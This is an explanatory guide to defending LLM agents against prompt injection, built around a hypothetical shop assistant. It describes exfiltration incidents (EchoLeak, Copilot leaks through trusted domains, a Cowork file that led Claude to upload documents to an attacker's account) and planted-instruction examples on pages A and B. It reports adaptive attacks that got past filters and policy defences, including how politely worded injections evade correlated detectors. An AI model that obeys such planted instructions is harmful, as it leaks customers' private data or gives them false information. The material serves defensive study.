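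Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97% by August 2026. High approval rates alone prove little, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

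The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is still good evidence that frequent prompts make people less attentive. A shop that asked an employee to approve every message would probably see the same decline.

Auto mode is better than tired reviewers, but its measured performance depends on the test. It stopped about 83% of overeager actions in Anthropic's set of 52 real cases. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of another stress test, gives a miss rate of 81%. That test varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because earlier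 rules let them through. The second-hand figure deserves caution, but the gap is too large for the shop to assume that the 83% rate would hold in other conditions.

Willison remains unconvinced by protections that rely on AI. He wants coding agents to run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with fixed limits on file access and network connections.

### Limits that apply whatever the model believes

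Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant has all three. It needs the order records and reads pages that outsiders can edit, so the most practical step is to restrict what it can send and where.

**Narrow permissions** reduce what a hijacked agent can do. The shop's order tool can take the customer's identity from her login instead of from the model. An agent following Page A's instruction could then reach only her orders. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete records, whatever the planted text tells it to do.

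**Credentials** should stay where the model can't read them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The user's passwords and keys stay outside it, and the machine gets a temporary token with limited rights, which Anthropic can revoke separately. In the shop, the order tool would hold the database password and give the model only the results.

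**Restricting outgoing connections** can stop a leak that every detector missed. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. It also cut permission prompts by 84%, because users don't have to approve actions confined to the sandbox.

Another incident at Anthropic showed that a list of approved destinations isn't enough. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its approved list. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic's fix also checks the account, rejecting any request that doesn't carry the session's own token. The two Copilot leaks through trusted domains had much the same cause. The shop should therefore approve particular uses of a service, such as sending a message from its own account to the customer, rather than the whole domain.

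**Fixed rules on tool calls** check the action and its arguments before the software carries it out. If $a$ is the proposed call and $P$ is the set of calls the policy permits, the software runs it only when

$$a \in P$$

For example, $P$ might permit a message only if the recipient is the signed-in customer. The rule doesn't depend on why the model proposed the call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) likewise distinguishes Progent, a system of such rules that guarantees whatever its policy specifies about arguments, from checks that rely on an LLM's judgement, which remain open to adaptive attacks. The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies, so the system will enforce a badly written policy just as reliably as a good one.

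### Do these limits survive an attacker who knows about them?

By June 2026, many detectors had failed under adaptive attack, but few independent tests had tried such attacks on limits outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* set out a method for testing these limits and reported a first trial, on Progent. An LLM writes Progent's policy and can widen it as the agent works, and ordinary software enforces it. The attack targeted that LLM and presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step.

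The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo and ran each experiment three times. The first four rows show attack success rates, and the last row shows the share of the user's tasks completed under attack.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
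| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The paper acknowledges that the tailored attack may have done worse than the standard one because its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The tailored attack was a single handwritten template that nobody revised after failures, so it represented an informed attacker more than a persistent one. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

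*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against an attacker who keeps trying. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and an LLM uses that result to revise the planted text over six rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard had stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks, but let through 28.0% after revision. ProtectAI's filter let through 15.4%, and Progent 7.7%. Progent also reduced completion of ordinary tasks by only up to 7 percentage points, whereas the two filters cut it by a quarter to a half because they removed text the agent needed.

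The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. Attacks on those tasks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against three filters. Progent and two similar systems kept the rate at or below 11% on every kind of task, partly because they often limited the agent to read-only tools when the request named no action. This restriction presumably also stops the agent from doing some of what the user wanted. In the shop, "how long do I have to return this?" is a much safer request than "do whatever the returns page says".

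Stricter designs separate planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines one such design, CaMeL, in which one LLM reads only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second LLM reads the untrusted text and can't change the program. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of the five models. The separation can also fail when several agents work together. If one agent reads a planted instruction and passes it on, the next agent's planner may treat it as a trusted request. A shop that gave retrieval and messaging to separate agents could create this weakness while trying to isolate them.

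Rules on tool calls are also harder to write for some agents than for others. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything by typing commands into a command line. Reading a file, installing a program and sending data all go through that one tool, so a rule about which tools the agent may use would do little to separate safe actions from harmful ones. Guard models gave limited protection, and attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on a set of attacks chosen for their high success rate. Firmer instructions in the prompt did better, cutting average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though their effect on ordinary tasks varied between models. The shop is in a better position because its assistant has two narrow tools, and the shop should avoid replacing them with a single general tool.

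### Why two detectors may be little better than one

If limits are costly, a developer may prefer to add a second detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. If they miss exactly the same attacks, together they still miss 10%.

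The errors of two real detectors are likely to fall somewhere between independent and identical, because some attacks are hard for all detectors. Suppose two detectors each check the same 1,000 planted instructions, 900 blunt and 100 polite, and each misses 20 of the blunt ones and 80 of the polite ones, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are random and independent within each group, both detectors will miss the same 64 polite instructions and fewer than one blunt one, on average. That is about 6.4% of the total, roughly six times the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. An attacker who notices this will send only polite instructions, and 64% of those will get through.

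In the study of paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a human reviewer would therefore have helped less than the separate scores suggest, although these were coding commands, not planted instructions.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest the same about filters, since all three were weak on the same open-ended tasks. The evidence is indirect because the attacker revised its text against each filter separately and never had to beat two at once. EchoLeak is a harsher case because the researchers built one attack to get past each check in turn. Multiplying the checks' average miss rates can't estimate how likely such an attack is to succeed.

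False alarms add up too. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless pages will together block up to 2% if either one can block a page. A second layer is more useful if it examines something different, such as the destination of a message instead of the wording of a page.

### A complete arrangement for the shop

The shop can now assign each problem to a layer of defence. It keeps its guard model for customers who ask for forbidden help, but neither page A nor page B involves such a request. It still wants the assistant to read pages that outsiders edit, such as pages with tips on descaling a kettle, so it has to assume that a planted instruction will sometimes reach the model.

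| Layer | Page A: send the order history away | Page B: "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Take return rules only from staff pages | Keeps page A out of answers about returns | Keeps page B out |
| Prompt shield on pages and tool results | May catch the hidden line | Finds no instruction |
| Order tool tied to the customer's login | Protects other customers' records | No effect |
| Messages only to the customer's own address | Blocks the outside recipient | No effect |
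| No outside links or images in answers | Closes another way out | No effect |
| Fact checker that uses staff pages | No effect | Should flag the false answer |
| Refund software that calculates the deadline | No effect | Prevents a wrong refund |

For page A, the decisive layer is the rule on recipients. The model writes the text of a message and the software fills in the address. If the model supplies a different address, the software refuses the call and alerts an employee. This alert is much stronger evidence of an attack than a flag from the shield. The shop also has to block the route used in the Copilot attacks, because a browser can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server, even if no message is sent.

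The prompt shield is still useful because it can remove many attacks before the model reads them and show staff which pages to inspect. Warnings in the system prompt are also easy to add. *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defences that change only the prompt. On average, they cut attack success on a coding agent from 6.00% to 1.69%. None reached zero, even though the test didn't let the attacker adapt to the defences.

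Page B needs different layers, because limits on actions don't stop false text. CaMeL's developers exclude that problem from its aims. The shop handles it mainly by choosing which sources the assistant uses. The fact checker then compares the answer with the staff page that gives 30 days, and never receives page B. If no staff page covers a question about returns, the assistant should refer the customer to an employee instead of using a page that anyone can edit.

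These restrictions will sometimes block legitimate requests. A customer who wants her receipt sent to her accountant will have to forward it herself or ask an employee. The shop can ask for human approval in a few cases like this, and an employee is more likely to read the requests if there are three a day rather than three hundred.

Retrieval and the fact checker, the two main defences against page B, both rely on the staff pages, so an attacker who takes over an employee's account and changes the return period from 30 days to 90 defeats both at once. The refund software should take that period from a separate record that page editors can't change. The assistant might still tell the customer "90 days", but the shop could find the altered page by comparing its pages with the record every night.
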